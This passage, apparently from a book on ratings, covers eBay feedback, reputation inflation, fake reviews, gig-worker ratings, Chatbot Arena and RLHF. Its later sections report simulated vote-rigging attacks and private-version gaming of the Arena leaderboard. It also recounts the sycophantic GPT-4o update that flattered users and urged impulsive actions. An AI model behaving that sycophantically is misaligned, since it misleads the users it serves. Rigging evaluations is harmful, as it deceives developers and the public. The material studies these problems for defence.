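eBay introduced the detailed ratings in spring 2007. Some buyers then praised a seller in public and complained in the anonymous ratings: of those who gave the lowest detailed scores, about 15% left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, but against 47% of those who gave equally low scores and also complained in public.

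The anonymous ratings worked, but the public ones were still distorted. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers neutral or negative ratings. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that after the change, negative ratings from buyers in electronics fell by 50%, low detailed ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. Buyers complained less even though they could now do so without risking a bad rating in return, which suggests that service had improved.

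Researchers disagree about what caused the improvement. Hui and colleagues attribute 49–77% of it to bad sellers leaving or losing business. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) credit better behaviour by sellers. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, they followed about 15,000 users and found that detailed ratings rose but sellers were no more likely to leave. Hui and colleagues reply that this sample contained too many established sellers, who rarely quit, and that the market also improves when bad sellers stay but sell less.

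Either way, the repair worked while billions of dollars were at stake. eBay was able to make it because it had the data, a commercial interest in buyers' trust and the power to change the rules. But the repair came 12 years after the first ratings, and it left sellers with less protection against buyers who threaten a bad review to get a refund.

### Reputation inflation

Hiding ratings prevents retaliation, but people can still give high ratings out of kindness. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online marketplace for freelance work that already hid each side's rating until both had rated or 14 days had passed. Between the start of 2007 and May 2016, the average rating that employers gave workers still rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and the share of jobs rated a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces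 for which the researchers obtained data.

Higher ratings could mean that the work had improved. To check, researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. Between 2006 and 2016 the average rating rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the later comments. The 0.61-star gap, about two-thirds of the rise, is reputation inflation, which means ratings rising without a matching rise in quality. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

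The estimate depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35–45% or more. If written praise has become inflated too, both figures are too low.

The marketplace had also asked employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire, 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Over nine months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

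In March 2015 the marketplace began publishing each worker's average private rating, updating it only after every five new ratings so that workers could not tell who had given which score. The formerly private ratings began to rise almost at once, while the written comments hardly changed. The ratings should have changed little if employers had inflated public ratings only because they feared revenge. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers do not want to damage a worker's prospects, but they also suggest that workers may have started asking for high private ratings once these mattered.

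In their model, a dissatisfied employer gives an honest bad rating only if

b > c × Δw

Here Δw is the pay the worker loses because of the bad rating, c is the share of that loss the employer feels, through guilt or a complaint, and b is the satisfaction of telling the truth. Once nearly everyone has five stars, a worker can lose the next job over a four, so considerate employers stop giving fours too. The model predicts less inflation in ratings of films and other products, where a bad rating doesn't hurt an individual the rater wants to spare. The same should hold when people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots.

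Here, high stakes made the ratings less reliable without anyone attacking the system. Employers rated less honestly when their ratings affected someone's income than when the ratings had no consequences.

### What a five-star rating still reveals

Filippas and colleagues illustrate their model with a site where half the workers are capable and do good work 80% of the time, and the other half do good work 20% of the time. Satisfied clients always give a good rating, but only some dissatisfied clients give a bad one.

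| Dissatisfied clients who give a bad rating | Good ratings for a capable worker | Good ratings for a poor worker | Chance that a worker with one good rating is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Half | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| One in ten | 98% | 92% | 52% |

Without any rating, the chance that a worker is good is 50%, so a good rating in the last row adds almost no information. A bad rating is still informative, since 80% of bad ratings go to poor workers, but only one rating in 20 is bad.

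A long record restores some of the lost information. Over 100 jobs, the capable worker would collect about two bad ratings and the poor one about eight. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. That result depends on the model, and it does little to help a newcomer with three ratings.

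The platform can also use information that it doesn't show to customers. The median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%, so the published percentage concealed most of the useful information about quality in the ratings. Nosko and Tadelis's *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, so that buyers who left no rating counted against the seller. When eBay's search results favoured sellers who did well on this measure, buyers were more likely to buy again, according to Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles*.

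### Fake reviews follow incentives

People have reviewed their own products for about as long as websites have published reviews. In 2004 a fault on Amazon's Canadian site revealed reviewers' names, and several turned out to be authors and publishers reviewing their own books. It is hard to measure how common this is because a good fake looks like an honest review.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia so that they didn't have to identify individual fakes. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia. If hotels were posting fakes, those with the most to gain should have better reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours should have worse ones. The researchers expected most fakes to come from independent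 hotels with small owners, because a large company caught cheating at one hotel could damage its reputation at many.

The results matched this prediction. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews. An independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to an independent hotel of this kind had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

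PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews* reports that TripAdvisor replied by pointing to the personalised service and value that its users describe. If those users like small hotels more than Expedia's customers do, that could explain the extra praise, but not so easily the extra complaints about the hotels next door.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, found a similar pattern among restaurants on Yelp. Yelp's software filtered out about 16% of reviews as suspicious, and they used these as a proxy for fraud. Restaurants had more suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which depend less on Yelp, had fewer. Restaurants received more suspicious negative reviews when they faced new competition. Yelp's filter makes mistakes, but businesses that Yelp caught buying reviews in a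 sting operation showed broadly the same pattern.

Requiring a purchase, as Expedia did, makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't rule them out. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Recruits bought the product at full price, posted a five-star review and got their money back through PayPal, so to Amazon each sale looked like a genuine customer's purchase.

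The products' ratings and sales rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests most of the products were poor and honest customers eventually corrected the ratings. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, long enough for a seller to profit.

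Sellers can also improve their ratings without fake ratings. *Harvesting Ratings* models a newcomer with a poor product who charges a low price at first. Customers rate value for money, so the newcomer collects good ratings and can raise the price later.

### AI-written reviews and the law

Language models have made reviews almost free to write. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and language models did no better.

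Specialised detectors may do better. Pangram Labs, which sells one, examined about 30,000 reviews of Amazon bestsellers in 2025 and classified 3% as AI-written. Of those, 93% carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label. Some probably came from honest customers who wanted help with their writing, so 3% is not an estimate of fraud. But the label doesn't rule out fraud, since the recruits in the Facebook groups would also have received it. AI makes fake reviews cheaper to write, but fakers still have to pay for accounts and purchases.

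Governments have tried to raise the penalty for manipulating reviews. In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule, effective that October, that bans reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, including AI-written ones. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, reviews by company insiders who do not disclose their connection, and threats to suppress criticism. A company that knowingly breaks the rule can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

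If the penalty is about $50,000 per fake review, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment costs a company $50 per fake on average, which is more than many fakes are worth. For comparison, the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift paid New York State $300,000 in 2009 to settle its entire fake-review case. But the penalty's deterrent effect depends on enforcement, and it hardly affects an overseas seller who can open a new account under another name.

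In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. The same month, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could turn a few words into a detailed review, because it had decided the order unduly burdened AI development. The agency still treats a business that posts fake reviews as breaking the law, but it is more reluctant to restrict the tools that write them.

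### When a rating can cost someone their job

On ride and delivery apps, customers' ratings partly replace a supervisor. In the mid-2010s, Uber drivers in several American cities risked losing access to the app if their average fell below about 4.6. A driver who gets five stars from 60% of passengers and four from the rest averages 4.6, even if every passenger thought the ride was good. Many passengers probably did not know that four stars could count against the driver. Those who did know had a reason to give five, and nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received a perfect score.

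Customers' prejudices can also affect who keeps working. In *Discriminating Tastes* (2017), Alex Rosenblat and colleagues point out that it is illegal for American employers to fire people because of their race, but a platform that acts on biased ratings can produce the same result without any manager intending it.

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tristan Botelho and colleagues found evidence of racial bias in ratings on a home-repair platform. Under five-star ratings, customers rated non-white workers less than a tenth of a star below white workers. Because ratings affected pay, non-white workers earned about 9% less for the same work. The gap disappeared after the platform switched to a thumbs up or down. The researchers think the simpler question made customers judge whether the job was good or bad, which left less room for mild prejudice. They studied only one platform, but the result suggests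 that a finer scale can do harm when most of the small differences it records have little to do with quality.

Some workers have challenged platforms' scores and decisions in court. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the food-delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against couriers by lowering their reliability scores for missed shifts without asking whether they had been ill or on strike. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions to drivers whose accounts it had closed. Since January 2025, Seattle has barred apps from removing a worker solely because of average customer ratings.

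The EU's Platform Work Directive, which took effect in December 2024, requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems, including those that use customer ratings, affect decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Self-employed workers have these rights too, and workers can take their ratings to another platform. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is hardly any evidence yet of how it works in practice.

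The directive makes it easier to correct a mistaken identity or a score that ignores a courier's illness. Ratings are harder to contest, because someone reviewing a rating can ask why a passenger gave two stars but often cannot find out whether the driver was rude or the passenger was prejudiced.

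## Chatbot Arena, from student project to industry scoreboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare AI models without knowing which company made them. This removes the fear of retaliation and the sympathy for workers that distorted marketplace ratings. But AI companies now gain a lot from ranking high, and the best-documented ways of doing so broke none of the site's rules on voting.

### From two answers to a ranking

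A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question and gets two answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site chooses the two models and shows their names only after the vote.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning:

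chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,300, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64%. The software looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. Two models that have never been paired with each other still get comparable scores if they have been paired with some of the same models.

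Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that this amounts to a Borda count, the points rule that made B the winner in the earlier example with 21 voters. Under this rule, adding or removing a third chatbot can change which of two others ranks higher.

### From Berkeley to a $3.1 billion company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In April 2025 its founders set up a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Investors put in $100 million that May. They put in another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026)). In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

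OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models, as The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports. According to TechCrunch (2026), the rankings also influence which AI companies get funding, and some of the ranked companies are Arena's backers. By June 2026 Arena was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

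Voters have almost nothing at stake. An ordinary visitor has no reason to lie about which answer is better, but also loses nothing by clicking carelessly. The companies being ranked get all the gain from a false result.

### False votes in simulations

An attacker who wants to vote for a particular model first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the source of the cost model described earlier, found that a simple program could do this more than 95% of the time.

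The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking and estimated that it would take roughly a thousand votes to change a model's position. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. But the site chooses which models appear, so an attacker would have to submit about 45,000 questions in the first case and 206,000 in the second to get the right model often enough. Limits on how fast one person can use the site make that difficult.

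*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a battle. Suppose X and Y have equal scores, and X owes much of its score to wins over Z. Votes against Z in its battles with other models make those wins count for less, so X's score falls and Y moves ahead. In a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes, rigged votes raised one small model by 15 places, while about 27,000 extra honest votes raised it by one.

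Both teams worked offline to avoid corrupting the real ranking, and both warned the operators in 2024. The operators, who helped the first team design defences, already had bot protection, limits on use and software to detect malicious users, and were adding logins and tests to tell people from bots. As of January 2025, they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Careful attackers would try to look like ordinary visitors, so some may have gone unnoticed.

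*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three votes in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, or deleting five, changed which model came first. So few changes were enough because the researchers could search all the votes for the most influential ones, and because the top two models must have been almost level. Across several data sets, it took about 13 times as many changes to give the lower model a clear lead, with no overlap between the two models' margins of error, as to put it just ahead, so readers who treat a near tie as a tie are much harder to mislead.

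*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) develops a firmer guarantee based on direct results between two models. If one model has beaten another 100 more times than it has lost, neither 99 forged votes nor 49 reversed ones can erase its lead.

A ranking with more votes is harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to the number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 rigged votes to a public set of about 100,000, which raised some models by as many as 20 places. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so the same effect there might take half a million rigged votes. Its coding and search rankings have only about 100,000 votes each and are much easier to manipulate.

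### Twenty-seven private versions

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. The developer sees each score privately and decides what to release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests, alongside about 400 public models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 public models. It found that Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had 27 private versions in the Arena between January and March 2025. It found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models in the ranking.

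According to the abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, and it ranked second. Meta had released a different model for download. The operators said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

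### How much of the best score is luck

Even if all 27 versions were equally good, each one's measured score would be a little too high or too low, because it rests on a limited number of votes. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. A single version's error is zero on average, but if a developer publishes only the best of the 27 scores, that score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

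If a version has 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Near even odds, one point of score changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points. With 3,000 votes, it falls to about six points.

| Equally good versions tested | Luck in the best score, in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
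|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%, which a user would hardly notice. But many models have similar scores, so a small bonus can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

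The paper's simulations are less convincing, because it reports in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points and in another that testing 20 adds only about 50.

Real versions of a model differ, so the winner is usually luckier and also better, at least at pleasing Arena's visitors. Private tests can also help a developer build a model that visitors like, by providing examples of what they ask and prefer. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers could receive up to 20% of the votes on their test models, and those that ran a model on their own servers saw every question sent to it.

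To estimate what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On a test made from Arena questions, the version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model, and the version trained with the most won 49.9%. On a broad test of knowledge, the version with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the version with none, 65.9% compared with 66.5%. The training improved the measure without making the model more knowledgeable, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

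### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered the main criticisms in turn.

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let favoured companies test privately | The policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for |
| Private testing can add 100 points | The figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades |
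| Identical copies get different scores | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
| Open models get only a small share of the battles | Their share is 40.9% if it includes models such as Llama, which anyone can download |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The researchers measured this on a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, not on Arena itself |
| The site shows big companies' models more often | It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience |

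The two sides' numbers are closer than their language suggests. The operators' figure of 11 points is close to the 14 that the simple calculation above gives for 50 versions. Singh and colleagues' figures for fully open models (8.9%) and other downloadable ones (29.7%) add up to 38.6%, close to the operators' 40.9%. The operators are right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is noise, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from it.

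Their claim that the effect fades is correct if the model stays the same. A version that gained 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes keeps only about two after 9,000 more votes. By then, the developer has already announced the ranking at launch, when it attracts the most attention.

The reply is weakest on fairness. The operators promised to state clearly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not done so. Even under the same rule, developers don't have an equal chance, because a small laboratory may have only one version to enter. The Decoder reports the operators' argument that helping developers find the version people like best is "a positive thing". That may well be true for users of that model, but the ranking then compares one company's best result out of 27 with another company's only result.

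### Gaming the ranking with honest votes

Private testing did more documented damage than false votes. Researchers have changed simulated rankings with false votes, but nobody has publicly shown that such votes changed the real ranking. Large developers tested many versions privately, and the company that tested the most reached second place with a model that differed from the one it offered for download.

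The condition for when an attack is worthwhile helps explain the difference. A company caught buying votes could suffer a scandal, but one that tests 27 versions is using a service the site offers, so it faces almost no expected penalty. Identity checks don't prevent this testing, because every vote is sincere and comes from a real visitor.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) shows when a developer can improve its best rank by entering near-copies of the same model, even if every vote is honest. It proposes asking developers to rank their own models and using those rankings in the calculation. The paper proves that a developer could then gain little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once.

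Fleisig and colleagues found that entering ten copies of another company's model raised some target models by as many as 15 places when the target usually beat the copied model but the target's rivals did not. Asking questions that suited the target worked about as well, even when the votes matched people's real preferences. For example, extra questions in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd to 18th. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

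These results again come from simulations on the small public data set, and an operator could easily spot a flood of Hungarian questions. Choosing questions by traits such as creativity or mathematical content would be harder to detect and worked almost as well. The researchers knew of no existing protection against either method. They tested a change to the formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. This change cut the largest gain from copied models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

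### What Arena changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several repairs. In July 2025 the site strengthened its filters for repeated questions and for attempts to make a model reveal its name, and began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. When it applied its filters more consistently to all votes in January 2026, the rankings hardly moved, which is some reassurance that the kinds of bad votes the filters can catch had not been distorting the rankings much.

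In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. It corrected the scores for both biases.

Private testing now has more rules. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after release. The operators originally promised this label only for developers that tested more than ten models at once, and set the number of fresh votes at 2,000. The final rule covers more models but doesn't specify a number of votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* directly addresses the problem with Meta's customised model by requiring a developer that wants a score before its official release to confirm in writing that the tested model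 is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Singh and colleagues had also asked for a public list of retired models, which Arena now keeps, and for a fairer way of choosing which models appear. Under the current policy, public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) gave new and leading models as an example of those exceptions. Reweighting can keep the scores fair, but developers still get more data from models that appear more often.

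Arena has not adopted their two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every private version and to limit each developer to perhaps three at a time. Its policy still allows several private versions "subject to our system's constraints", and developers can still withdraw them. The company now has far more money to spend on defences than the Berkeley project did, but a strict limit would most restrict the large developers, whose business it wants.

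## Ratings and comparisons used to train AI models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare finished models. AI developers collect similar comparisons to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Careless ratings matter more in training than in the Arena, because they can change the answers a chatbot gives to everyone instead of just making a ranking slightly less accurate.

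### How ratings change a model

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. First, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Then a program called the reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces the human raters in this last stage because they could never judge all the answers that training produces.

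The reward model gives each answer a score. The standard version converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as Chatbot Arena but on a different scale. A lead of 0.4 means a probability of about 60%. Each answer gets only one score, even though people disagree about what makes a good answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the reward model represents a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices.

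A model trained only to maximise the score could drift into strange text, so developers also penalise it for moving away from its starting point. A number, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual measure of drift, the best balance between score and penalty changes the odds of one answer over another to

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / λ)

A mild preference among raters can produce a model that flatters nearly every time. Suppose a model initially chooses a flattering answer over a frank one 20% of the time, and raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time. Flattery rises to 27% if λ is 1, and to 94% if λ is 0.1.

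### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

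OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how the user felt about an answer at the time, which may be long before they find out whether the advice was good.

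The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change, including the use of thumbs-up data, had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and neither account includes a test that separates the effects of the changes.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The update did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, and OpenAI released it because those users liked it.

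That trial was a poor check on this problem. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups would tend to do well.

By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to consider a trial phase for volunteers. It kept using user feedback but said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

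OpenAI's update failed without anyone needing to manipulate the feedback. Users clicked on answers they liked, and the training made the model produce more answers like those. OpenAI could repair the damage within days because it controlled the model and could restore an old copy.

Some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. Fortune (2026) reports more protests over its retirement in 2026. The protesters were defending versions released after the April update, and people who protest are probably not typical users. Still, their attachment illustrates why a developer can't treat users' approval as proof that a model is good for them.

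### How much raters like agreement

A common explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this explanation on three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader, which had matched human judgements about 92% of the time, to score how far each answer agreed with the user, then checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable answer.

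| Data set | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred agreeable answers in all three, but only slightly in the last. Some of that preference is reasonable, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right, but it is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Arena visitors still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

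The researchers also compared claims by how much was at stake for the user. In the Arena data, the lean towards agreement grew from 8 points for the least consequential claims to 16 for the most consequential, but in HH-RLHF it shrank from 13 to 3. Arena visitors judge replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up, so the Arena result is probably the better guide to the feedback OpenAI collected.

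These figures weaken the claim that people generally want flattery, but training can still turn a modest preference for it into a strong tendency to flatter, as the calculation with λ shows. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove the risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small model with judges whose written criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, which the researchers had picked as likely to reward sycophancy, and another with judges instructed to play those values down. The first agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often.

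### One labeller who exaggerates

So far the raters have been honest. Now suppose five raters score how warm a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean and the median, or middle score, are both 4. If the rater who wants 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 4.8, closer to the 6 that rater wants, while the median stays at 4.

Labellers can exaggerate in comparisons too. The standard formula assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less, so someone who picks the warmer answer every time appears to care a great deal.

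In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), labeller 1 cares only about detail and labeller 2 only about warmth. The training method picks whichever of two styles gives them the higher total satisfaction.

| | Balanced style | Detailed but cold style |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1's true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.75 |
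| Labeller 2's true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1's reported satisfaction after falsely claiming to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false claim | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Honest reports produce the balanced style. The false claim produces the cold one, so labeller 1 gains 0.25 and labeller 2 loses everything.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one published training method, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the labeller slightly prefers a behaviour that is nearly worthless to everyone. The behaviour comes with a feature that matters to nobody, and the labeller gets the method to pick it by pretending to care intensely about that feature. This works because the other labellers' preferences are so mild that one extreme report outweighs them all. The others would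 win if they cared as strongly as the labeller pretends to.

### The cost of making honesty pay

A developer might want a strategyproof method, under which no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such method can, in the worst case, produce a policy (a way for the model to behave) that does k times worse than the best possible one.

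The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method without randomness must in effect obey one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options. Suppose 99 of 100 labellers love policy B and get nothing from policy A, while the last likes both but slightly prefers A. A method that obeys the last labeller picks A, which gives a total satisfaction of 1, whereas B would give almost 100. Adding randomness doesn't improve the worst case. If the labellers broadly agreed, obeying one of them would reduce total satisfaction only slightly.

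The paper's compromise starts by estimating how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error. It takes the median value for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. The guarantees rest on three main assumptions:

- A labeller's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows.
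- The developer can adjust each feature independently of the others.
- Each labeller's comparisons cover the whole range of behaviour that the training could produce.

The second assumption splits one complicated choice into many simple ones, each on a single scale. Using the median then discourages exaggeration, as it did for the three neighbours planning a party. But real features are often linked. A chatbot that refuses more of the dangerous requests will usually refuse some harmless ones too.

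Under these assumptions, labellers may still gain a little by misreporting, because the method only estimates what they value. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeller halves the limit on that gain. The policy also approaches the best possible one as labellers and comparisons increase, but the proof requires a great many comparisons. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error bound the same. The bound may be pessimistic, so fewer comparisons might be enough in practice.

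The median also has a drawback that better data would not remove. If the fifth labeller in the warmth example really did want a 10, the mean of 4.8 would properly reflect that, but the median would not. The median is the same whether a high rating comes from a lonely user who badly needs a warm reply or from one who is exaggerating. For the same reason, the policy approaches the best one only if the median approaches the average, which does not happen when a few people care much more than everyone else.

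The median also does not protect against Sybil attacks. If two false accounts each added a score of 10 to the original five scores, the median would rise from 4 to 5.

### When honest comparisons hide strong feelings

Even if every labeller is honest, RLHF can produce a model that leaves people much less satisfied than they could be. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio of average satisfaction under the best possible model to average satisfaction under the trained one. If the distortion is 3, users may get, on average, only a third of the satisfaction that the best possible model would give them.

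The loss arises because comparisons reveal which answer people prefer more clearly than how much they prefer it. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and people choose according to

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B)))

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they like better. With β at 5, consider 100 users and two answers:

| | Satisfaction with A | Satisfaction with B | Chance of choosing A |
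|---|---|---|---|
| 19 enthusiasts | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 81 others | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.081 | 49.5% |

Answer B narrowly wins, although A gives more than twice as much satisfaction on average. The enthusiasts care ten times as much as the others, but the most they can do is choose A every time.

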